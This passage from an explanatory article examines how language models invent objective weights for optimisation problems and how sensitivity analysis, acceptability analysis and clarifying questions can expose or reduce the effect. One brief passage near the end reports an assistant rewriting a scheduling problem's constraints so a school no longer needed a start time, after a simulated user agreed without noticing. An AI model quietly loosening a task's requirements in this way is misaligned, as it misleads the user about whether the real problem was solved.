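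The solver minimises three totals, all in minutes: the couriers' travel time to pickup points, delivery delay and pickup delay. In the first city there were 349 orders and 284 couriers. The table lists the user's requests in order, with the weights the language model wrote for travel, delivery delay and pickup delay.

| Request | Weights | Travel | Delivery delay | Pickup delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
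| 1. Balance the goals | 1, 1, 1 | 340 | 166 | 0 |
| 2. Minimise delivery delay | None (delivery delay first) | 381 | 144 | 0 |
| 3. Minimise pickup travel | 1, 0.1, 0.1 | 286 | 368 | 9 |
| 4. Between 2 and 3 | 0.47, 0.44, 0.09 | 329 | 177 | 0 |
| 5. Between 3 and 4 | 0.668, 0.245, 0.086 | 314 | 204 | 9 |
| 6. Between 3 and 5 | 0.834, 0.1725, 0.093 | 307 | 230 | 9 |
| 7. Another one around 4 | 0.4, 0.5, 0.1 | 350 | 158 | 0 |

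All seven requests led to different totals, and switching between some of them doesn't require a large change in the weights. If the weights apply directly to minutes, assignment 1 is the best of the seven only when a minute of delivery delay counts 1 to 1.25 times as much as a minute of travel.

Two of the requests produced weights exactly at the ends of this range. With equal weights, assignments 1 and 4 both score 506. With weights of 0.4 and 0.5, assignments 1 and 7 both score 219. In both cases the solver could have returned the other assignment.

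The practical difference can be tiny, however. Moving from assignment 1 to assignment 4 saves 11 minutes of travel and adds 11 minutes of delivery delay, about two seconds per order. Moving from assignment 2 to assignment 3 is a bigger change, since it raises the total delivery delay from 144 to 368 minutes.

The request to minimise pickup travel produced a weighted sum in the first city, but a nearly identical request in the second city, which had 449 orders, produced a lexicographic ordering with travel first. The resulting assignment needed only 336 minutes of travel but had 1,629 minutes of delivery delay and 105 minutes of pickup delay.

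With the first city's weights of 1, 0.1 and 0.1, this assignment would have scored 509. A later request in the same session produced an assignment with 429 minutes of travel, 439 minutes of delivery delay and five minutes of pickup delay, which would have scored 473, so a solver using those weights should not have returned the first assignment. The two conversations had different histories and different data, so this is not a clean repeat of one request, but it shows how much the choice of structure can matter.

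Ceyhan describes another request in the second city as a translation error. The user asked to minimise delivery delay, and the language model gave delay a weight of 0.8 and the other goals 0.1 each. The solver returned an assignment with a delay of 288 minutes. The user then asked to minimise the delay further and to know the lowest achievable value. The model first used the same weights, and the solver returned the same assignment. When the user repeated the request word for word, the model raised the weight on delay to 0.9, and the delay fell to 285 minutes.

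ParetoChat instructs the language model to look for different weights after a duplicate solution, so the change from 0.8 to 0.9 isn't clear evidence of run-to-run variation. The ratio of the delivery delay weight to the travel weight rose from 8 to 18, past 11.7, where the two assignments tie. The original weights were wrong according to the user's literal request. But avoiding the last three minutes of delay added 35 minutes of travel, so a dispatcher might well have preferred the assignment those weights produced.

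The user finally asked for the lexicographic method by name. The new assignment had the same travel and delivery delay as the previous one, but ten minutes of pickup delay instead of four. A lexicographic optimum can't be worse than another assignment on one objective and equal on the rest, so the solver must have failed to find one. Ceyhan acknowledges that the company's algorithm doesn't guarantee optimal solutions. Some of the differences between assignments in both cities may therefore come from the solver rather than the weights.

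Language models also invent weights when asked for something "between" two earlier solutions. ParetoChat tells the language model to average the two sets of weights, and in the second city one such request received exactly the average. But a lexicographic order has no weights to average. For request 4 in the first city, the language model had to combine the lexicographic order from request 2 with the weights from request 3. It wrote the weights that averaging would give if the lexicographic order were replaced by weights of 0.8 on delivery delay and 0.1 on each of the other goals, which turns a strict priority into an eight-to-one ratio.

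### Scores for places on a trip

A language model can also invent a separate number for every item in a problem. *LAPPI* (Kuroki, Nakagawa and colleagues, 2025) describes a trip planner in which GPT-4 scores each place from 0 to 10 according to the traveller's stated interests and estimates how long a visit takes. The solver Gurobi then chooses the route with the highest total score, less a small deduction for time, that fits within a time limit.

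Twelve people used the system to plan day trips in cities they had never visited. They rated it more efficient and easier than planning with Google Maps, web search and ChatGPT. These ratings suggest that people liked planning this way, but don't show whether the routes depended on the exact scores.

The formula suggests that invented scores would sometimes change the route. It deducts 0.1 points per unit of time, and the prompts give visit lengths in hours. If the solver also uses hours, one extra point offsets up to ten hours, and the trips could last at most seven to ten hours. The scores would then almost entirely determine which route is chosen among those that fit the time limit. For example, if a traveller has time for only one of two museums that take equally long to reach and visit, changing their scores from 8 and 7 in one run to 7 and 8 in another would change which museum is on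 the route.

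## How can sensitivity analysis show whether the variation matters?

Goel and colleagues could compare their nurse rosters with a published optimum. The delivery company has no published penalty, but it can compare its runs with one another and find out whether their differences change the plan. This is a form of sensitivity analysis, the study of how a result responds to changes in the numbers behind it. The company can proceed as follows:

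1. Send the request to the language model several times, repeat this with other wordings and other models, and save every formulation.
2. Set aside the formulations that contradict the request.
3. Convert the weights to a common unit, such as dollars per late order.
4. Solve each remaining formulation on the same data with the same solver settings.
5. Group the runs by the plan they lead to.
6. Score every plan under every run's weights.
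7. Compare the weights with the breakpoints.

The company should decide what counts as a contradiction before it looks at the plans. A formulation that rewards late orders clearly contradicts the request, and so does one that ignores van capacity. The company should keep a formulation with a penalty of $500, because nothing in the request rules it out. If the company discarded every penalty that looked odd, the remaining runs would agree more closely and the test would understate the variation. It should also count the formulations it discards, because if six out of 20 contradict the request, that is a more urgent problem than the size of the penalty.

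Runs that put lateness first or forbid late orders have no penalty to convert. They still count in the fifth step but can't provide a dollar score for the sixth.

One day's data may not be typical. On a quiet day, every run might lead to the same plan because one plan is both cheap and delivers on time. The company can solve the saved formulations again with data from a busy Friday or a day when a van broke down, which takes only solver time.

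### Ten runs of the delivery request

Suppose the company collects ten weighted-sum formulations, with penalties of $25, $30, $30, $40, $45, $60, $100, $100, $100 and $500 per late order. Five formulations select plan B, four select plan C and one selects plan D.

So the variation does change the plan. To see how much is at stake, the company can calculate each plan's regret, which is how much worse it scores than the best plan at the same penalty:

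$$R(p, w) = \text{score}(p, w) - \min_q \text{score}(q, w).$$

At a penalty of $100, for example, plan B scores 1600 and plan C scores 1450, so B has a regret of $150. The table gives each plan's regret in dollars, followed by its average score over the ten runs.

| Penalty | Runs | A | B | E | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $25 | 1 | 25 | **0** | 75 | 75 | 375 |
| $30 | 2 | 50 | **0** | 70 | 60 | 350 |
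| $40 | 1 | 100 | **0** | 60 | 30 | 300 |
| $45 | 1 | 125 | **0** | 55 | 15 | 275 |
| $60 | 1 | 230 | 30 | 70 | **0** | 230 |
| $100 | 3 | 550 | 150 | 150 | **0** | 150 |
| $500 | 1 | 4400 | 2000 | 1600 | 650 | **0** |
| Largest regret | 10 | 4400 | 2000 | 1600 | 650 | **375** |
| Largest regret without the $500 run | 9 | 550 | 150 | 150 | **75** | 375 |
| Average score | 10 | 2030 | 1615 | 1612 | **1456** | 1600 |

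More runs select plan B than any other plan, but C has the lowest average score and D has the smallest maximum regret. Without the $500 run, C has the smallest maximum regret as well.

Counting runs treats a plan that loses by $15 the same as one that loses by $2,000. The average score accounts for these amounts, but it is appropriate only if every run deserves equal weight. Because each plan's score is linear in the penalty, the plan with the lowest average score is the best plan at the average penalty, which is $103. One extreme run can therefore change the result. If the highest penalty were $1,300 instead of $500, the average penalty would be $183 and plan D would have the lowest average score.

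Minimising the maximum regret requires no assumption about how likely each penalty is, but the result can depend entirely on the most extreme penalties. In this example, plan D's maximum regret comes from the run with the lowest penalty ($25) and plan C's from the run with the highest ($500), so the other eight runs could have any penalties in between without changing the result. Collecting more runs can only widen this range, so a company with 100 runs may get a different answer from a company with ten, even if both use the same model.

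The unit of regret can also affect which plan looks best. The table uses dollars, but the company could divide each score by that run's penalty to measure regret in late orders. This doesn't change the ranking of the plans within any run, but plan C replaces plan D as the plan with the smallest maximum regret, at the equivalent of three late orders compared with 15 for D. The average changes as well, and narrowly favours B over C. These results change because runs with high penalties have the most influence when regret is measured in dollars, where each late order adds so much to the score, while runs with low penalties have the most influence when it is measured in late orders.

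If a company gets different answers in the two units, its choice depends on more than the data, but some comparisons are still reliable. For penalties between $25 and $100, choosing the wrong plan between B and C costs at most $150, whichever run's penalty is used to measure the loss. If the $500 penalty were right, choosing plan B could cost $2000. The company can therefore concentrate on whether a penalty as high as $500 is realistic.

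### How far the weights can move

The table doesn't show how close each run came to selecting another plan. Decision analysts measure this with a weight stability interval, the range in which one weight can vary without changing the ranking of the options. The idea dates to *Weight stability intervals in multicriteria decision aid* (Mareschal, 1988). In *Weight stability intervals for multi-criteria decision analysis using the weighted sum model* (2026), O'Shea, Deeney and colleagues calculate exact intervals for weighted sums without simulation. They then identify the most sensitive weights by how far each can rise or fall before the ranking changes.

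The interval depends on how much of the ranking has to stay the same. At a penalty of $30, the order of the plans is B, A, C, E, D. Plans C and E change places at $25 and plans A and C at $31.25, so the full ranking holds only between those two penalties. Plan B stays first from $20 to $50. The company will carry out only one plan, so it needs the wider interval. Reporting the narrower one would make the choice of plan B look more sensitive to the penalty than it is.

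Flachs and De Smet (2026), in *Recent developments in sensitivity analysis for PROMETHEE methods*, distinguish how far the weights can move without changing a result from how far they have to move to reach a different one. (PROMETHEE is a family of methods that rank options by comparing them in pairs.) Mareschal and Wolters (1995) studied the smallest change in the weights that puts a chosen option first. For a weighted sum that the company minimises, with weights that add up to one, the problem is

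$$\min_{\lambda'} \sum_r |\lambda'_r - \lambda_r| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_r \lambda'_r f_r(p) \le \sum_r \lambda'_r f_r(q) \ \text{ for every plan } q,$$

where $\lambda$ contains the original weights, $\lambda'$ contains the new ones, which must also be non-negative and add up to one, and $p$ is the plan that should come first. A solver can handle this as a linear program.

In the delivery example, the company can read the answers from the breakpoints. The penalty has to rise from $30 to $50 to put plan C first, and to $175 to put plan D first. No penalty puts plan E first.

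The company should compare these distances with the spread of its runs. In the ten-run example, the standard deviation of the natural logarithm of the penalty is 0.89, so a typical run differs from the geometric mean by a factor of about 2.4. Nine of the ten penalties are within a factor of 1.75 of a breakpoint. Ordinary variation between runs is therefore enough to change the plan. If the breakpoints had been at $5 and $2000, all ten penalties would have led to the same plan.

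Raising and lowering the weights of a single formulation by 10% doesn't reveal the variation between runs. The plan stays the same under this test for all ten formulations. A penalty of $45 leads to plan B at both $40.50 and $49.50, a penalty of $60 leads to plan C at both $54 and $66, and a penalty of $500 still leads to plan D. An analyst who saved only the first run would call its plan robust whichever run that was, although the runs lead to three different plans and their penalties differ by a factor of 20.

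The effect of a 10% change also depends on how the model is formulated. If a run writes weights that add up to one and applies them to unscaled cost and lateness, a $30 penalty becomes a weight of about 0.968 on lateness. Lowering that weight by 10% and adding the difference to the weight on cost reduces the penalty to $6.75, at which plan A is optimal. It is better to vary the penalty itself over a range at least as wide as the spread of penalties across the runs.

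With three or more goals, the company should also change several weights together. Doan and De Smet (2018), in *An alternative weight sensitivity analysis for PROMETHEE II rankings*, point out that stability intervals consider one criterion at a time. Each run of a language model produces a full set of weights, so scoring every plan under every set, as in the regret table, tests combinations that a model has written. It does not test the combinations that lie between them.

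### Acceptability analysis

Another way to fill these gaps is to test a very large number of weights. Lahdelma, Hokkanen and Salminen (1998), in *SMAA*, introduced a method for doing this, stochastic multicriteria acceptability analysis (the original title has "multiobjective"). Decision-makers don't have to provide weights. The analyst instead works out which weights would make each option the best one. The share of plausible weights that do so is the option's acceptability index:

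$$b(p) = \int_{W(p)} f(\lambda)\, d\lambda,$$

where $W(p)$ is the stability region of plan $p$ and $f$ describes how plausible each set of weights is. According to Tervonen, who wrote a doctoral thesis on the method, analysts represent a complete lack of information by treating all non-negative weights that add up to one as equally plausible.

Analysts usually estimate the index by drawing random weights, finding the best option for each draw and counting how often each option is best. Tervonen calculates that 9,604 draws are enough to estimate an index to within one percentage point with 95% confidence, regardless of the number of goals.

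The delivery example has only two goals, so it needs no simulation. If the company rescales both by their ranges, each share is the length of an interval:

| Plan | Weights on lateness that select it | Acceptability index | Central weight on lateness | Equivalent penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 to 0.25 | 25% | 0.125 | $9 |
| B | 0.25 to 0.455 | 20% | 0.352 | $33 |
| C | 0.455 to 0.745 | 29% | 0.600 | $90 |
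| D | 0.745 to 1 | 26% | 0.872 | $410 |
| E | None | 0% | None | None |

A plan's central weight is the average of the weights that rank it first. Tervonen describes it as the preferences of a typical decision-maker who supports that plan. Those preferences can be easier to discuss than an abstract weight. A manager who finds plan D's central weight of $410 per late order absurd has a reason to doubt that plan.

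The method also produces a confidence factor, which is the probability that an option comes first at its own central weights when the data are uncertain. The costs and numbers of late orders are fixed for all five plans, so each plan that can win has a confidence factor of 100%. If traffic gave plan C a 20% chance of four late orders instead of two, its confidence factor would fall to 80%, because with four late orders it would cost more than plan E for the same number and could not come first.

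In *SMAA-2*, Lahdelma and Salminen (2001) extended the analysis from first place to every rank, partly to find good compromises. Plan B has the lowest index of the four plans that can come first, but it comes first or second for 62.5% of the weights. Plan C does so for 66%, and plans A and D each do so for less than 40%.

Even a little information can change the shares a lot. If the company says that lateness deserves more weight than cost after rescaling, plans A and B drop out, leaving plan C with 49% and plan D with 51%.

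The shares also depend on how the analyst scales the goals, as Tervonen warns, so they can change even when nobody's opinion about late orders does. If the weights apply to raw dollars and late orders, plan A's share is 95%, because most pairs of weights that add up to one amount to a penalty below $20. If the analyst removes plan D and recalculates the ranges, plan A's share rises from 25% to 39%.

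Tervonen describes a more realistic application, which compared ten elevator configurations for an office building by cost, floor area and four measures of waiting and travel time. Because the time measures were closely related and would together have had too much influence, the researchers required weights of at least 0.1 on cost and on floor area. Using 100,000 random draws, they eliminated half of the configurations based on their confidence factors. Four of the remaining five had good acceptability, so the researchers still needed some judgement to choose the one they recommended as a compromise.

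### Why a share of runs is not a probability

The company could replace the evenly spread weights with the ten penalties from its runs. The acceptability indices would then be 50% for plan B, 40% for plan C and 10% for plan D. These numbers estimate how likely the next run is to lead to each plan, not how likely each plan is to be right for the company.

*Inducing a probability distribution in Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis* (Arcidiacono, Corrente and Greco, 2023) points out that acceptability indices depend on the assumed distribution of the weights. Analysts generally treat all sampled weights as equally probable, but the paper argues that they may not be. It proposes inferring the probabilities from the decision-maker's own comparisons of options. The method finds a set of weights that fits these comparisons and gives less probability to sets further from it.

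A language model's runs don't contain information of this kind about the delivery company. The distribution of the model's penalties depends on its training, the wording of the request and the sampling settings. Raising the temperature in the earlier example made plan C less common, even though the company's customers and costs stayed the same.

Running the request thousands of times would measure more precisely how often the language model produces each weight, but it wouldn't solve this problem. One answer from a manager could be decisive. If the manager says that plan C is definitely better than plan B, the penalty must be above $50, and plan B's share falls to zero even though half of the runs selected it.

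### Separating the effects of runs, wordings and models

The company needs to run each combination of model and wording more than once to learn whether the variation comes from the model, the wording or the run. Suppose it tests two models with two wordings, runs each combination twice and gets the following penalties, which are also invented.

| | Wording 1 | Wording 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | $15 and $60 | $30 and $120 |
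| Model 2 | $60 and $240 | $30 and $120 |

The geometric mean penalty is about $42 for model 1 and $85 for model 2, but this twofold difference could easily be due to chance, because repeating the same request on the same model changes the penalty by a factor of four in every cell.

An analysis of variance can check this. With logarithms to base 2, one unit is a doubling, and the averages in the four cells are 1, 2, 3 and 2 doublings above $15. Let $M$ be the number of models, $Q$ the number of wordings and $R$ the number of runs in each cell. The analyst calculates four quantities called mean squares:

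- $S_{\text{run}}$ is the average variance between runs in the same cell.
- $S_m$ is $QR$ times the variance of the models' averages.
- $S_q$ is $MR$ times the variance of the wordings' averages.
- $S_{mq}$ measures how far the cell averages are from what separate model and wording effects would predict. It is $R$ times the sum of the squared differences, divided by $(M-1)(Q-1)$.

If models and wordings had no effect, all four would be equal on average. The variances due to the combination, the model and the wording are therefore estimated by the excess:

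$$\hat\sigma^2_{mq} = \frac{S_{mq} - S_{\text{run}}}{R}, \qquad \hat\sigma^2_m = \frac{S_m - S_{mq}}{QR}, \qquad \hat\sigma^2_q = \frac{S_q - S_{mq}}{MR}.$$

Here $S_{\text{run}}$, $S_m$ and $S_{mq}$ are all 2, and $S_q$ is zero. The first two estimates are zero and the third is negative. Analysts normally replace a negative estimate with zero. The eight penalties give no evidence that the model or the wording matters.

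If each cell had ten runs, with the same averages and the same variance between runs, the conclusion would be different. $S_m$ and $S_{mq}$ would both be 10, and the variance due to the combination would be 0.8, compared with 2 between runs. It would then be misleading to say that model 2 simply doubles the penalty, because the table shows that its typical penalty is four times model 1's with wording 1 and the same as model 1's with wording 2.

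Two models and two wordings are too few for precise estimates of this kind. A company that always uses the same model has little reason to average over models and can study the wordings and runs for that model alone. If some runs have no penalty, the company can instead compare how often each combination leads to each plan.

Published error bars may leave out the variation between runs. Goel and colleagues calculated theirs by resampling the benchmark problems 10,000 times. These bars show how much the accuracy depends on which problems are in the sample, but not how much it would change if someone ran the same problems again.

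The benchmark also shows that the choice of language model can affect a comparison of methods. On 45 problems with Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, code generation solved 44.4% and ASTOR solved 26.7%. With GPT-5, ASTOR was ahead, by 73.3% to 68.9%. The GPT-5 gap is only two problems, so repeating the runs might reverse it, but the Gemini gap is eight.

### How many runs are enough?

Suppose ten runs all lead to plan C. If each run independently has a probability $p$ of leading to a different plan, the chance that $n$ runs show no difference is $(1-p)^n$. The highest $p$ that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

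$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

For ten runs, the limit is 26%, so the company can't rule out that about a quarter of all runs would lead to another plan. It needs 59 identical decisions to bring the limit below 5% and 299 to bring it below 1%.

Doctors have the same problem when an operation has gone well every time so far. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend the approximation $3/n$ for more than 30 cases. It gives 5.1% for 59 runs. For ten runs it gives 30%, but the exact formula is better for tests that small.

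Small tests may also miss rare penalties. If one run in ten writes a penalty as high as $500, a test of ten runs has a 35% chance of containing none. Plan C would then have the best average score and the lowest maximum regret in the regret table, and the company would not consider plan D.

The 26% limit is deliberately cautious, so it is a poor estimate to use in further calculations. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using such limits to be conservative can backfire in later decisions. Suppose a different plan would cost the company $500. Multiplying by 26% gives an expected loss of $130. A Bayesian calculation that initially treats every $p$ as equally plausible gives an expected probability of 1/12 after ten identical runs, and a loss of about $42. The Jeffreys prior, another common starting assumption, gives a loss of about $23. The paper notes that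 supposedly uninformative assumptions can lead to conflicting advice, and recommends using whatever information is available.

*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that combining several upper limits overstates the risk. Suppose the company tests 20 different requests ten times each, and each request leads to the same plan every time. Adding up the 20 limits would give about five requests that could change plan on the next run. But no request changed plan in any of the 200 runs, so at 95% confidence the average probability of a change is at most 1.5%, or 0.3 requests out of 20.

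The penalties are more informative than the plans. If ten penalties cluster around $94 and typically differ from it by a factor of 1.2, both breakpoints of plan C are about three standard deviations away on the logarithmic scale. Under a normal distribution, fewer than 2% of further runs would cross either breakpoint, even after allowing for the small sample. If the penalties cluster around $55, the same ten decisions are much less reassuring. However, a normal distribution fitted to ten ordinary runs doesn't account for the occasional run that sets the penalty at $500 or forbids late orders altogether, so it can't replace a larger test.

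These limits apply only to the conditions the company tested. Fifty-nine identical decisions from one wording and one day's data don't show what decisions another wording would lead to, or what decisions the same formulations would give on a busier day.

### Plans with equal scores and different victims

A test that groups runs by score can miss differences that matter to customers. Suppose plan C has two versions, both costing $1250 with two late orders, but the late orders are in the north of the city in one and in the south in the other. Every weighted sum of cost and late orders scores the two versions equally, so the regret between them is zero.

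Benchmarks can have the same limitation. In LexiBench, Goel and colleagues count a formulation as correct if it reaches the best possible objective values, whichever optimal solution it returns. This is a sensible way to check a formulation, but it doesn't show who benefits from the solution. With the published weights for the nurse rosters, one broken strong preference scores the same as three broken slight ones, so a roster that disappoints one nurse can score the same as a roster that disappoints three.

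The company can check how much freedom a tie leaves. It first finds the best score $z^*$, then fixes the score at that value and asks the solver for the fewest and the most late orders in each district $g$:

$$\min_x \ \text{or} \ \max_x \ \text{late}_g(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{score}(x) = z^*.$$

If the north can have from zero to two late orders at the same score, the objective doesn't determine which district gets the late orders. The company may also want to allow scores slightly above $z^*$, since spending one more dollar might keep one district from getting both late orders.

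Perfect agreement between runs can be bad for some customers. If the solver always breaks the tie the same way, perhaps because the north comes last in the data file, the same district could have late orders every day. Solving one saved formulation several times, with the districts in a different order each time, would show whether this is happening. If the late orders move from north to south while the score stays the same, the order of the data file determines which customers wait.

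## What can be done when the decision depends on an invented weight?

The ten runs of the delivery request produce three different plans, and the request doesn't contain the judgement needed to choose between them. The obvious person to ask is the planner who wrote the request.

### Asking about missing facts

Ge and colleagues built a benchmark, OR-Clarify, to measure how well language models ask questions before they write a formulation. It contains 100 planning requests from which they removed 178 facts about objectives, constraints and assumptions, such as whether a delivery route has to end where it started. The model can question a simulated user, which is given the missing facts but reveals them only when asked. A run succeeds if the model asks about every important missing fact before declaring itself ready.

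With basic instructions, none of the four models in the study succeeded in 60% of runs. The best, Claude Opus 4.8, reached 58.3%.

InterOPT, a method from the same paper, has the language model keep a list of gaps in the request. The model looks for gaps in six categories, including trade-offs between goals and whether each rule is hard or soft. It then writes three questions about gaps on the list, picks one to ask, and updates the list after the answer. The model decides when to stop. The table shows results for DeepSeek V4 Pro. For the comparison, Ge and colleagues adapted the interview stage of ORPilot, another modelling system.

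| Type of question | Method | Successful runs | Questions per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Basic | 47.2% | 3.2 |
| Open | InterOPT | 53.8% | 4.8 |
| Open | ORPilot interview | 58.3% | 4.9 |
| Multiple choice | Basic | 50.6% | 2.4 |
| Multiple choice | InterOPT | 67.5% | 10.0 |

InterOPT did best with multiple-choice questions, but it asked roughly four times as many questions as the basic method. With open questions, it stopped too early in 40.6% of runs.

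A multiple-choice question may not list the right answer. In the basic method, the simulated user could write in a correction, and did so for 132 of 1,129 answers. When the user had to pick the closest option instead, the success rate fell from 50.6% to 44.7%. If the question is about a missing penalty, options such as $10, $50 and $100 could also bias the user's answer towards those values.

Ge and colleagues left the numbers in the requests visible, so their results don't show whether a language model would ask for a missing penalty. InterOPT's instructions also allow the model to stop when the only remaining uncertainty concerns data collection, and a model could easily put a missing penalty in that category.

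### Asking for missing numbers

SAILOR, the system by Sadeghi and colleagues that marks each number as known or guessed, prompts for missing numbers, including penalties. It initially gives each guessed number a range from a hundredth of the guess to 100 times the guess. It varies each one over this range, solves the problem again, and measures mainly how much the objective value changes. It then prompts for the numbers that are both uncertain and influential, writes each answer into the code and solves again.

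Sadeghi and colleagues withheld numbers from 1,723 problems drawn from seven existing benchmarks. When the system asked no questions, its objective value matched the correct one in 5.6% to 34.2% of problems, depending on the benchmark. When it asked questions, the match rate was 27.0% to 87.6%, with an average of 1.4 to 5.7 questions per problem. Some of the gain may come from also letting the language model revise its remaining guesses after each answer.

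Asking about numbers can't fix a formulation whose structure is wrong. On the hardest benchmark, SAILOR matched the correct value in 27.0% of problems, but even with complete requests the figure was only 46.0%.

The simulated user always revealed the exact number, which a real planner may not know.

Sadeghi and colleagues also acknowledge that a matching objective value doesn't guarantee the intended decision. For example, a $30 penalty and a limit of two late orders both give 1250 but select different plans. A system can also select the right plan and be marked wrong. If the true penalty is $100 and the system uses $120, the plan is correct, but its objective value is 1490 instead of 1450, so it counts as a miss.

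For the same reason, the change in the objective value is a poor guide to which question matters. Raising the penalty from $60 to $170 adds 220 to the best score without changing the plan, while raising it from $45 to $55 adds only 35 but changes the plan from B to C. Sadeghi and colleagues found no clear benefit from ranking questions by influence. The average match rate across the seven benchmarks was 66.4% with the ranking and 66.1% without it, so they turned it off by default. They scored the results by objective value, so their test doesn't show whether ranking questions by their effect on the plan would help.

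### Turning a breakpoint into a question

To choose a plan, the company only needs to know whether the penalty is above or below each breakpoint, not its exact value. Each breakpoint corresponds to a choice between two plans. At $50, the choice is between B and C, so the company can be asked, "Would you pay $150 to avoid three late orders?"

If the manager says yes, the penalty is at least $50, which rules out plans A and B. The next question is whether avoiding the last two late orders is worth another $350. The manager chooses plan D if it is and plan C if it isn't. If the manager says no to the first question, the next one is whether avoiding five late orders is worth $100, which decides between A and B. Either way, two answers are enough. Each answer can halve the list, so a problem with 200 breakpoints needs at most eight questions.

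SAILOR can also ask whether a number is above or below a threshold, but it bases the threshold on its own uncertainty rather than on the breakpoints. If the language model guesses $30, the initial range is $0.30 to $3,000. If SAILOR used the middle of that range as the threshold, it would ask whether a late order costs the company more than about $1,500. Most managers would say no, and all four plans would still be possible.

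Breakpoint questions treat every late order as equally bad. Suppose the manager wouldn't pay $150 to avoid three late orders but would pay $500 to avoid all five, because the company could then advertise that it is never late. No single penalty fits both answers, since the first implies less than $50 per late order and the second at least $100. After the first answer, the search would move on to plans A and B and never offer plan D. One extra question about a plan that the search has ruled out can reveal such a conflict. If it does, the formulation needs a different structure, such as a separate bonus for a day without late orders.

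The questions also miss plan E, because they compare only plans that are optimal under some penalty. They also depend on the day's data. If the manager chooses plan C, the company learns that its penalty is between $50 and $175. It doesn't need to ask again the next day if the breakpoints are at $30 and $200, but it does if there is a breakpoint at $80.

A manager who is nearly indifferent between two plans may answer differently on another day, but the mistake then matters little by the manager's own standard. Misunderstanding the question would be more serious. Neither benchmark tests for such misunderstandings, because both use simulated users.

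### Offering several formulations

A system can also show the planner several results to choose from. Straitouri, Kim and Tambe (2026), in *Generating Robust Portfolios of Optimization Models using Large Language Models*, propose a way to pick which formulations to show. A language model, the generator, writes many formulations for one request, and an evaluator, which can be the same model, ranks them. The method adds formulations to a portfolio from the top of the ranking down, until the generator's probabilities for them add up to at least $1-\alpha$. The user chooses $\alpha$, and a smaller value gives a larger portfolio.

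The paper assumes that people would rank the formulations in some definite order. If the portfolio contains $k$ formulations, its coverage is the share of them that are among the $k$ that people would rank highest. Straitouri and colleagues prove two results:

- If the evaluator ranks the formulations exactly as people would, the coverage is 100%, however bad the generator is.
- If the generator never gives a worse formulation a higher probability than a better one, and $\alpha$ is below one half, the coverage is more than $(1-2\alpha)/k$, however bad the evaluator is.

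The second result holds because people's $k$ favourites are then the $k$ most probable formulations, so their total probability, like the portfolio's, is at least $1-\alpha$, which is more than one half. Two sets that don't overlap can't both have a probability above one half, so the portfolio must contain at least one of the favourites, though it may contain only one. With eight formulations and an $\alpha$ of 0.1, the formula guarantees a coverage of more than 10%, and a single favourite is enough to meet this because it gives 12.5%.

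Neither assumption is plausible for a missing penalty. Suppose the company would pay $60 to prevent a late order. For either assumption to hold, the generator would have to write 60 at least as often as 100, or the evaluator would have to rank 60 first. Nothing in the delivery request would lead either model to do so.

Straitouri and colleagues had GPT-5.4 nano write 50 candidate formulations for each of 25 problems and rank them by its own average scores. They then compared portfolios of two, four, six and eight candidates with random selections of the same size. They cautiously judged each portfolio by its worst formulation, and their portfolios consistently did better than the random ones. GPT-5.4, which had access to the correct solutions, scored the formulations for this comparison, and no person took part. Because the problems had correct solutions, the experiment shows that the method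 filters out bad formulations, but not that it finds the penalty a company would prefer.

Different formulations in a portfolio can lead to the same plan. Suppose the delivery company treats the shares of its ten runs as probabilities and sets $\alpha$ to 0.4, and the evaluator prefers high penalties. The portfolio then contains the penalties $500, $100, $60 and $45, which account for 60% of the runs. They lead to plans D, C, C and B. A manager who compared the four formulations might spend time choosing between $100 and $60, although both lead to plan C that day. It would be better to solve the formulations first and show the manager the three plans with their costs and late orders.

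### Talking about concrete plans

A planner who sees a plan can also ask for changes, as users of ParetoChat do. To measure how much such a conversation helps, Drossman and colleagues simulated 436 principals, parents and other decision-makers, each with hidden preferences about the start times of the ten schools. An assistant running on GPT-4.1 proposed schedules, and a conversation succeeded if it reached a schedule as good as possible for that decision-maker.

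| Interaction | Successes | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None (default schedule) | 8.3% | 0.56 |
| One message and one reply | 16.7% | 0.70 |
| One message that shares everything, and one reply | 26.3% | 0.75 |
| Full conversation | 65.1% | 0.93 |

A more complete first request therefore helped much less than a conversation, which took 6.5 turns on average. Some simulated decision-makers asked for a later start at their own school and mentioned crowding only after seeing a schedule in which too many students started at the same time.

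The simulated decision-makers had an advantage because, unlike real ones, they could look up whether a schedule was the best possible for them, and half could also see which of their goals it missed. Among those who spoke in vague terms and could look up only whether the schedule was the best possible, the success rate was 44.0%.

The assistant could change the formulation only by changing the weight on a goal, capping a goal, fixing or forbidding a start time for a school, or removing a constraint. An otherwise similar assistant that wrote its own code succeeded in 54.8% of conversations. In one conversation, it offered to leave some schools without a start time, and the simulated principal agreed without noticing the problem. The assistant then rewrote the constraints so that one school no longer needed a start time. A general chatbot without problem-specific instructions or tools succeeded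 in 31.4% of conversations with GPT-4.1 and 44.7% with GPT-5. GPT-5 is now an old model, so the benefit of a specialised assistant may have shrunk further.

In a conversation, an invented weight is only a first guess, but it can decide the outcome if the planner stops early. An assistant that starts with a $30 penalty shows the delivery manager plan B, and the conversation may end there if the manager finds five late orders acceptable. An assistant that starts with $100 shows plan C, which the same manager may also accept. If the assistant showed the next plan up and the next plan down with each proposal, the result would depend less on the starting penalty, because the manager would see that B and C differ by $150.

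### Letting the language model revise its own weights

Conversations take time, so some systems let the language model react to the results in the user's place. *LISTEN to Your Preferences* (Jovine, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes two such methods. Both start from a person's written priorities and a long list of options. In LISTEN-U, the language model writes weights, a program finds the option with the best weighted sum, and the model examines that option and revises the weights. LISTEN-T uses no weights; the language model picks a favourite from each of several random batches of options, then picks a winner from those favourites.

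Jovine and colleagues tested both methods on two flight searches, a choice of headphones and a choice among 4,938 university exam timetables. For each task, one experienced person wrote down the priorities and ranked the most relevant options. Over 40 runs per setting, both methods tended to pick options that this person ranked higher than the picks of simpler automatic methods, such as asking the language model to rank the whole list at once.

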